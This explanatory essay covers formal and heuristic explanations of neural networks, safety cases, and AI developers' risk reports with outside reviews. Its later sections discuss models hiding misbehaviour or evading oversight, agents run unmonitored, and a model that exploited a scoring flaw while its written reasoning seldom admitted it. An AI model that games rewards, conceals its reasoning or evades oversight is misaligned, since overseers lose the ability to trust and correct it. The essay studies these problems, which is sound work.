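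Accepting a weaker guarantee doesn't remove the difficulty. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied sets of features that fix the output with a given probability, say 95%. They proved that it is generally infeasible to decide whether a small set of this kind exists, or to approximate the smallest one reasonably well.

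Researchers have still made progress on small networks. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the exact checks with quickly calculated upper and lower limits on the network's output. These limits are always valid but sometimes loose, so the program may keep a pixel it could have released, but never releases one it needed to keep. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the best earlier method took 57 seconds on average and gave explanations of 160 of the image's 784 pixels. Adding the new method reduced this to 34 seconds and 114 pixels. For a network that recognizes traffic signs, the new method alone took 7 seconds instead of 185 and gave slightly smaller explanations. The team also explained outputs of ResNet-2B, a network for small colour photographs, and believe nobody had produced formal explanations for such a complex architecture before. ResNet-2B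 is still tiny compared with the networks people use every day.

The guarantee is also restricted to small changes, because in the digit experiments Ω(x) contained only images in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.05. The 114 pixels therefore guarantee the answer if there is faint noise in the rest of the picture, but not if somebody draws on it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise certifies findings about a network's internal workings for a limited neighbourhood of inputs.

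### How understanding shortens a proof

A proof can also cover a network's accuracy over all its inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues produced such proofs for 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each transformer had learned to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, so a computer can try them all. Doing so proves that the networks are right 99.92% of the time on average, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and doesn't show how the networks work.

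The team then worked out that the networks give larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size. A network then copies the number with the most weight, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

This knowledge allows a shorter proof. Because the network combines the numbers in a weighted average, if it gets a varied sequence wrong, it must also get at least one of certain simpler sequences wrong. For example, it must be right on 50, 12, 7, 30 if it is right on every sequence that ends in 30, has 50 as its largest number and contains at most one other number, either 12 or 7. The proof therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. It needs about four million times fewer operations and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy.

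To shorten the proof further, the team replaced parts of the network with the simplified versions from their explanation and assumed the worst case for any difference between the two. The next table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
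| Also simplify the network's parts | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplify one part further, with a crude limit on the error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. A guarantee of 70.2% means that this proof can't rule out failures on the other 29.8% of sequences, not that the networks fail on them.

The guaranteed figure can also serve as a score for the explanation. Some of the short proofs assume that a number's weight depends only on its size. Among proofs of the same kind and length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks in which this assumption was closer to the truth. The score measures faithfulness rather than plausibility, because nobody has to judge whether the explanation sounds right. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes using compact proofs to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity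 of an explanation that researchers found by other means.

An explanation can be scored this way only if somebody can turn it into a proof. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since done so for networks that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and related operations, and more detailed explanations again gave better guarantees. They had to write the proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to doing the same for larger networks.

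Larger networks also have more places for errors to add up. Suppose an explanation describes 10,000 parts of a network and gets each one wrong by one unit, up or down. If the errors are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the total is typically around 100. But unless someone can prove that they cancel, the guarantee has to allow for a total of 10,000. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in their small networks. When they simplified three of a network's components separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel.

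A bank would have the more basic problem that it could not state a claim to prove about its network's accuracy on future applicants, because nobody can write down which of them will repay their loans. The team could state its claim because the largest of four numbers has a mathematical definition and the team could specify that all sequences were equally likely.

### Assuming that errors are unrelated

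The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, thinks that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside that work in 2024, proposes assuming instead that errors are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. ARC calls the result a heuristic explanation. People already reason this way about π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its digits are zeros, but a tenth is the sensible estimate because the digits have no known pattern. If someone found a pattern, the estimate would change.

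*Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) traces a similar change in twentieth-century philosophy of science, from treating explanation as logical deduction to accepting statistical explanations as well.

When ARC applied its approach to the networks that pick the largest number, the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were. But unlike a guarantee, an estimate can be too high, which is more dangerous than being too low when deciding whether a system is safe.

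ARC also proposes a way to measure how much a heuristic explanation explains, which it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The unit is the bit. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly calling one toss of a fair coin carries one bit. The first term counts the details that the explanation had to take as given, and the second counts what still looks like luck. An explanation can't score well just by listing everything, because every detail adds to the first term.

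ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has two halves that receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The first part of the explanation is that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND, which takes one bit to specify. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

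The next step is to compare the two halves at 15 matching places. At each place, either both halves have a NOT gate, neither does, or only one does. These details follow a regular pattern and take 15 bits to specify. They make the two halves slightly more likely to disagree than agree, which raises the chance of a TRUE output from 75% to about 78.1%. The remaining surprise falls to 91.17 bits, but adding the 15 bits leaves the total almost unchanged.

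Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. There are seven such pairs, which add seven bits to the total. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, this means that one half always computes the opposite of the other. One half must therefore output TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise is left.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
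|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final OR gate | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

The last explanation is also a proof. The two before it are not, but the method still counts the part of the behaviour they explain. If the total matches the amount of deliberate design or training that went into the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and the search can stop.

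The figures depend on which alternatives were possible. Noticing the OR gate counts as one bit because the gate was one of two equally likely alternatives. For a trained network, someone would first have to decide what the alternatives were, and a different choice could change which explanation is judged best.

The winning explanation may also be useless to a human reader. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because the explanation is meant for an algorithm that uses it to estimate how the network will behave. Such an explanation could help an engineer who needs a failure rate, but a rejected loan applicant would learn nothing from it.

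### Progress since 2025

In 2025 ARC reorganized its research around a more specific goal, which *ARC progress update* describes as outperforming random sampling. ARC wants to estimate a network's behaviour from its parameters more accurately than it could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

For example, suppose someone wants to know what share of the whole numbers below about a billion have an even number of prime factors. They check 1,000 at random and find that 520 do. A pollster would estimate 52%. A researcher using ARC's approach would never assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. They would start by assuming that the share is a half and that the result for one number is unrelated to the result for any other. Checking 1,000 numbers then provides no evidence about the rest, so the estimate stays almost exactly at 50%, which is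 much closer to the truth.

In May 2026, ARC reported its first clear success with neural networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network without running it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. (It often took longer in practice, because nobody had tuned the program for speed.)

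The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. A test on N random inputs reveals almost nothing about an outcome much rarer than one in N. With a similar amount of computing, ARC's algorithm sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for outcomes a hundred times rarer than one in N.

However, these networks were untrained, with random parameters. The algorithm doesn't yet work on trained networks, which contain structure from training that it doesn't track. One ARC researcher, writing personally in 2026, says the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of finding and using such structure, and that continued failure to find one it does understand would be "a huge red flag". Examining a finished network may not be enough to find the structure, since cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and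 outputs. ARC therefore plans to record the structure as training creates it.

Critics doubt that the method would catch the behaviour that matters most. One argues, in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, that an explanation of limited size would have to reliably cover scheming, meaning a model's hidden pursuit of aims that its makers don't share. A commenter on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* prefers a less ambitious programme that tests and improves the assumptions researchers already make when they analyse models. That seems a sensible use of the idea even if the larger plan fails, because an engineer who assumes that two parts of a network don't interact can at least state the assumption and look for exceptions.

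### Guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers want to keep the guarantee. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a programme called guaranteed safe AI, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, if the world model is correct, the system meets the specification. The verifier could check each plan that a large network proposes, as the checker in the self-driving car does, so the proof need not cover the inside of the network.

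This avoids much of ARC's objection, but it depends more on the world model. Critics doubt that anyone can write an accurate enough model of a hospital or an economy, and a plan proved safe in a wrong model can still be harmful. Jones's point also applies to the specification, because somebody has to define harm before a verifier can rule it out.

The programme is most convincing where the system's surroundings are simple or don't matter. Proving the bank's income rule requires no world model, because the rule concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. Proving that a medical pump never exceeds a set dose requires a model of the pump, which engineers can test thoroughly. But proving that the treatment never harms the patient requires a model of the patient, which is harder to test.

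### The enormous theorem

Even mathematicians, whose standard is proof, have relied for decades on an argument that nobody had fully checked. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as a molecule breaks down into atoms. The classification of finite simple groups lists all of these, and its proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *The Enormous Theorem*, published in Scientific American in December 1985, presented the classification as an established result. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) reported that a team of mathematicians was still partway through rewriting the proof in 2015.

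On 26 October 2026, Axiom Math released a fully computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were more serious. The most serious was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. According to Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026), the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

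So the mathematicians who relied on the classification were right to do so, although some of the reasoning behind it was faulty. Anyone who learned from the published proof why the Unbalanced Group Theorem holds learned a faulty reason for a true result. The case supports trusting an argument that many experts have studied and used, and that a single counterexample could have overturned. It gives much less support for trusting an attribution that one program has just produced and nobody has tried to refute.

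The computer-checked Lean version follows the structure of the human proof and is far more certain, but the human proof is better for a reader who wants to know why the list is complete. Checking a proof can also take more computing power than a reader has. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. A proof that tries all 16.8 million sequences of four numbers is small by comparison, but it explains nothing about the network.

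The classification also shows how much can depend on the wording of a theorem. Its Lean statement uses about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families on the list. In November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully, and considered the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right. The proof would have failed if a definition had wrongly left out a simple group, because the list would have been incomplete, but it might still have succeeded if a definition had wrongly let in extra groups.

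## Safety cases: how engineers justify confidence without certainty

A mathematician can wait for a proof, but engineers often have to decide whether a machine may run before anybody can prove it safe. In nuclear power and several other industries, they set out their reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, compare it to a legal case. A lawyer with fingerprints and witnesses still has to argue that they show guilt, and an engineer with test results still has to argue that they show safety. (Many engineers say "assurance case", a wider term that also covers properties such as security.)

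### A safety case for an obstacle alarm

Suppose a warehouse fits its forklift trucks with rear cameras. An image classifier, which is a trained neural network, sounds an alarm when it detects a person or an object behind a reversing truck. The safety case starts from a top claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. (All the figures are invented.)

| Claim | What supports it |
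|---|---|
| The alarm is acceptably safe for trucks reversing in this warehouse | It fails to give a timely warning of at most 2 obstacles in 1,000 |
| It fails to give a timely warning of at most 2 obstacles in 1,000 | The limits for the camera, the classifier and the timing, which add up to 2 in 1,000 |
| The camera gives no usable image of at most 1 obstacle in 2,000 | Hardware tests |
| The classifier misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000 | A test on 8,000 obstacles, and the claim that the classifier responds to obstacles |
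| The classifier responds to obstacles and not to their surroundings | Saliency maps |
| The alarm sounds too late for at most 1 obstacle in 2,000 | Braking trials |

Somebody has to justify calling a 2 in 1,000 chance of failure acceptable, perhaps by pointing out that drivers also look behind them. The arithmetic is easier, because the chance that at least one of the three parts fails can't exceed the sum of their individual chances of failing, whether or not the failures are related.

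In the test, the classifier missed 2 of the 8,000 obstacles. If its true miss rate were 1 in 1,000, a test of this size would show two or fewer misses only 1.4% of the time. But most of the obstacle photographs in both training and testing came from an aisle with a blue floor. The classifier may have learned to treat blue floors as a sign of obstacles, and then it would do worse in the other aisles. The engineers therefore also claim that the classifier responds to the obstacles themselves. As evidence, they compute saliency maps for 500 test images. In 470 of them, most of the highlighted area lies on the obstacle.

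### From something measured to something useful

Bloomfield and Rushby would call the count of 470 maps out of 500 a claim about "something measured", and the claim that the classifier responds to obstacles a claim about "something useful". To infer the second from the first, the engineers need another claim, for example that the classifier's output depends on the regions this saliency method highlights in images like these. That claim is about the method, not the forklift, and more maps from the same method can't establish it.

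Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the gap with a problem from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, so it counted bullet holes in planes that returned from combat. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines only 1.11. Armouring the fuselage because it had more holes would have been a mistake, because the count included only planes that had survived. Those planes had come back despite heavy damage to the fuselage, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes. The warehouse engineers would make the same mistake if they computed maps only for the obstacles that the classifier had detected.

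Even a relevant measurement may be weak evidence. One way to score it, from the codebreaker and statistician I. J. Good, is

weight of E for C = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where C is the useful claim and E the evidence. Suppose that a classifier that responds to obstacles would produce maps this good 90% of the time, and that one relying on the floor would do so 60% of the time, because the method tends to highlight prominent objects anyway. The ratio is 1.5. Engineers who were 80% confident in the claim before they saw the maps should be about 86% confident afterwards. That may look respectable, but they had nearly all of it beforehand.

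Suppose they edit the obstacles out of the photographs, leave the blue floor, and find that the alarm stops. If a classifier that responds to obstacles would pass this test 90% of the time and one that relies on the floor only 5%, the ratio is 18, and their confidence rises from 80% to about 98.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for evidence like this, which would be surprising if the claim were false. They also recommend that a second item of evidence differ in kind from the first, since anyone who had seen one set of good maps would expect a second set to be good too.

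### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach to safety cases Assurance 2.0. Its most distinctive rule is that every reasoning step should be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. If the smaller claims only "strongly suggest" the larger one, either the reasoning is fallacious or a claim is missing, and either flaw could leave a danger unnoticed. Even when every step is deductive, the conclusion is still only plausible because the premises are only plausible.

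In the forklift case, the argument divides warning failures among the camera, the classifier and the timing. This step is deductive only if a warning cannot fail in any other way. Assurance 2.0 requires the engineers to state that condition as a "side-claim" and support it. When they try, someone may point out that drivers in this warehouse wear ear defenders and might not hear the alarm. The argument was missing a claim that the driver notices the alarm, and the truck probably needs a flashing light.

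An objection like this is a defeater, a doubt that, if true, would undermine an argument or a piece of evidence. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers handle one. It may start as a vague note that something seems wrong, which they sharpen into a definite claim and investigate. If the claim is false, they keep the investigation on record for anyone who later has the same worry. If it is true, they either change the argument, and perhaps the system too, or accept the flaw as a residual doubt that they judge insignificant.

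Until the engineers settle a defeater, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. These claims may still be true, since the alarm may be safe even if one of the reasons for thinking so is bad.

Engineers building a safety case aim for what philosophers call indefeasible belief. They needn't remove every doubt, but they must have looked hard enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Once they reach that point, they can stop working on the case. The standard is demanding and depends on judgement, because engineers can't be sure they have thought of every objection.

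Replacing that judgement with a number is difficult because the obvious calculations can give strange results. If a case rests on ten claims and the engineers are 99% confident in each, multiplying gives about 90% for the top claim. Deleting one claim and its evidence raises the product to 91%, even though the argument is now worse. Bloomfield and Rushby once proposed this calculation for comparing cases already judged sound, but by August 2025 they no longer recommended it for general use. They also cite Graydon and Holloway, who studied twelve other methods for calculating confidence and found that all of them could give implausible results.

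### Removing reasons for doubt

Goodenough and colleagues are less strict about deduction. They think the reasoning in a safety case usually has the form

if E, then (usually) C, unless R, S, T, …

where E is the evidence, C the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. The dots matter, because the list of exceptions is never complete. On this view, confidence grows as engineers identify reasons for doubt and eliminate them. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed establishing a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Engineers who build a whole safety case this way call it eliminative argumentation. They try to refute the claim that the system is unsafe.

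Assurance 2.0 can accommodate such a case but favors a positive argument, with defeaters as a check on it. In practice, the two approaches measure progress differently. Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by how many of the identified defeaters the engineers have eliminated. A team that thinks of three doubts and eliminates all three would therefore get a perfect score. A team that thinks of twenty and eliminates eighteen would not, though it has probably learned more. The count is useful for showing what remains to be done, but it is a poor way to compare two systems, because a team can score better by identifying fewer doubts and a trivial doubt counts as much as a serious one.

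Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, an undercutting defeater is a reason the claim might be false even if the evidence is correct, and an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. All three can be raised against the saliency maps for the forklift alarm.

| Defeater | Kind | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier warns about blue floors | Rebutting | Edit obstacles out of blue-floor images and into images of other aisles. The warnings should follow the obstacles |
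| The maps would look the same if the classifier relied on the floor | Undercutting | Train a second classifier to rely on the floor, and randomize the parameters of the first. The maps should change clearly in both cases |
| The 470 good maps don't represent the classifier in use | Undermining | Recompute the maps on the version in the trucks, for a random sample that includes missed obstacles, and have someone else count |

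The undercutting defeater is the most dangerous because saliency methods have often marked the same regions regardless of what the network had learned. If these maps do the same, the engineers must drop them from the argument. That may not weaken the argument much, because a successful editing experiment, which addresses the rebutting defeater, is direct evidence that the classifier responds to obstacles, and the maps then add little. The maps may have been most useful earlier, if a few odd ones led someone to suspect that the classifier was relying on the floor.

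New evidence can also reduce confidence. Goodenough and colleagues cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that two different arguments for the same claim can, in theory, justify less confidence than one alone, because the second may cast doubt on the first. If the maps had highlighted the floor in most images, the good test score would have been less reassuring.

### Safety cases for systems that nobody understands

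Even if the engineers answer all three defeaters, they won't know how the classifier recognizes a person, or whether it would recognize one lying down. No trained network of any size allows the "near-complete understanding" on which Bloomfield and Rushby base confidence. They wrote their account of Assurance 2.0 mainly for conventional systems, such as flight controls, and discuss machine learning elsewhere.

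*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) proposes relying on the network as little as possible. Simpler systems, some of which engineers can understand almost completely, guard against failures in the opaque part. On a forklift, for example, a laser scanner could stop the truck whenever anything came within a metre. The safety case would then rest mostly on the scanner and the brakes, and a missed warning would usually lead to a sudden stop instead of an injury. Bloomfield and colleagues also note that engineers who discover a flaw can sometimes add a monitor to detect the dangerous condition while the system is running.

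A guard's usefulness is limited by the information it has. The scanner can't tell a person from the pallet that the driver is trying to reach, so drivers may want to switch it off. A guard that could tell them apart would need to recognize people, which again requires a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is hard to avoid in cars and many other machines. They suggest placing less trust in each network, for example by using several different ones or restricting each to a narrow range of conditions. They list explanations as a possible aid, but not as a substitute for understanding.

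Researchers at the University of York have studied what explanations can contribute to a safety case. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable argument that a system is interpretable enough. Engineers have to show that they chose the right method and format for the audience, the setting and the time available. In *The role of explainability in assuring safety of machine learning in healthcare*, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied explanation methods to a system that advises on taking patients off mechanical ventilation. They concluded that explanations are valuable evidence but can't assure safety by themselves. That fits the forklift case, where the maps support only one of several claims and need another claim to do so.

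In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA expects developers to identify who needs an explanation and why. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need information that helps them check or reconstruct what the system did, while a pilot needs something clear and relevant in time to act on it. EASA also asks developers to show how confident the system is in its output and to monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for. In November 2025, it proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. None of this requires a complete account of the network's computation. For the forklift, a light that comes on when the camera image is too dark for the classifier would probably help the driver more than a saliency map.

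### The loss of the Nimrod

A safety case can also make people less careful. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence in the years before the accident.

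In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger from the pipe and prevented the accident. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about two-fifths of the hazards open without making this clear to its customer.

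Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the format makes such failures more likely. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will be prone to confirmation bias, looking for evidence that supports their conclusion and overlooking evidence against it. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in traditional hazard analysis.

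Defeaters are partly a reply to this criticism. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to raise doubts deliberately to guard against confirmation bias, and an eliminative argument starts from the claim that the system is unsafe, much as Leveson recommends. This should help, but the developers still choose which doubts to record, so a team that already believes the aircraft is safe can list only defeaters it knows how to refute.

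The other reply is independent review. In Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, assessors examine the developers' case instead of rebuilding it, and can raise their own defeaters or commission a separate analysis. But the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser too, the defence technology company QinetiQ. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ supported the work without properly reading BAE Systems' reports. Independent review is little use unless reviewers have the time and access to find mistakes and are willing to withhold approval. Haddon-Cave didn't recommend abolishing safety cases. He wanted them shorter and easier to understand, and suggested calling them "risk cases", a name that would remind their authors to look for risks.

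### AI companies' risk reports

Some AI developers now publish documents that resemble safety cases. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

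In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how people used the model. In its review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

METR's objections closely fit the categories of Goodenough and colleagues. Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one survey question as a negative one, which is an undermining defeater because the evidence was wrong. The sample was also small, and earlier METR research had found that people's estimates in such surveys are poorly calibrated, so even a correct count would be weak evidence about the risk. This is an undercutting defeater because it challenges the inference from the survey answers to the conclusion that the model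 could not automate research. METR also pointed out that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate it. The argument had omitted this route to harm, as the forklift case had omitted the ear defenders.

But METR had no rebutting defeater. Later evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to agree that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. A reader who checked only whether METR endorsed the conclusion would have missed this. METR also reviewed an updated version and expected the public report to change accordingly, which is how the process should work. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed another Anthropic report, on possible sabotage by the same model, and criticized the strength of its reasoning in several places.

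By August, the format was closer to a real safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) organizes its argument about misalignment (harmful behaviour that the developers didn't intend) into eight numbered claims, several with subclaims, and lists limitations. Under Assurance 2.0, some of its steps would still need more support. For example, the report claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely", but two of the four supporting claims are that this is "unlikely" and the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

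Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together, and these might. Two of them are that Anthropic's experience with earlier models suggests no such problem and that its tests of the new ones found none. If models could hide their misbehaviour, both reasons would look just as strong. Anthropic addresses this by separately claiming that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade its oversight on purpose. Much of the argument therefore depends on that claim, which is also the hardest to test, because a model that could hide its misbehaviour might also hide this ability.

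Anthropic acknowledges the problem, listing among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than it believes. Listing these defeaters is better than leaving them out. But Assurance 2.0 allows engineers to accept a doubt only if they judge it insignificant, which is difficult when so many other claims depend on the one in doubt. By that standard, the top claim would count as unsupported, though the risk may well be as low as Anthropic believes.

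The report also contains material that embarrasses the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists some of it, including an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and without restrictions. The Nimrod's safety case was less open about its hazards. Still, readers can't tell from such disclosures what else the company knows.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's model descriptions and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but he concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposes giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, as bank supervisors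 sometimes have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for its competitors.

Reviews of the August report show how much access matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older arrangement. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized METR's position as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low.

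In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much greater access, including extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold exists to prompt action before the risk becomes high, so a disagreement about it matters even when both sides agree that the risk is currently low.

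Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence might increase the risk under review. But the redactions leave readers to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that, by METR's account, often had several plausible interpretations.

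Ajeya Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation of an earlier incident involving AI agents, thinks it is premature to talk of verifying safety cases. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to cleanly confirm or refute. The forklift engineers committed to a figure of 2 failures in 1,000, which a run of bad tests could prove wrong. It is much harder to say what would refute "very low, but not fully negligible". Cotra would rather have companies and outside investigators produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators.

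Cotra is right that a well-structured argument can't make up for missing evidence. But the structure helped METR show where the February report failed, and it lets a reader of the August report see how much depends on the claim about covert capabilities. METR's November assessment partly addresses the problem of redactions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't examine what Anthropic withheld, but they can see which parts of METR's reasoning they have to take on trust.

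## What partial explanations of language models are worth

Much of Anthropic's August risk report depends on the claim that its models can't easily hide misbehaviour. To test such a claim, investigators have to find out how a language model reached its outputs. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Investigators can read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. They can also try to interpret a model's activations, the numbers the network computes to produce each token. Both sources are incomplete and sometimes wrong, but investigators have used each to correct a mistaken conclusion about a model.

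### Written reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, can add 36 and 59 without writing out intermediate steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that the network uses two routes at once. One route estimates the sum at about 92. The other works out only the last digit, using something like a memorized table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

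Carrying the 1 is how schools teach addition, and it is a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, but it isn't what the network did. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add by one process and learned to explain addition by another, which was imitating explanations in its training data written by people who carry the 1.

The evidence is better for the internal route than for the written one because the researchers could interfere with the internal route. The model uses the same last-digit table when it completes a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and predicts the year 1995. When the team replaced the entry for 6 plus 9 with the entry for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

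Haiku explained its sum only after giving the answer, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. Newer models often write their reasoning first. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested how much this reasoning leaves out. Like Zaman and Srivastava, they planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. They also trained a model on tasks where a planted flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but on most of the tasks its written reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

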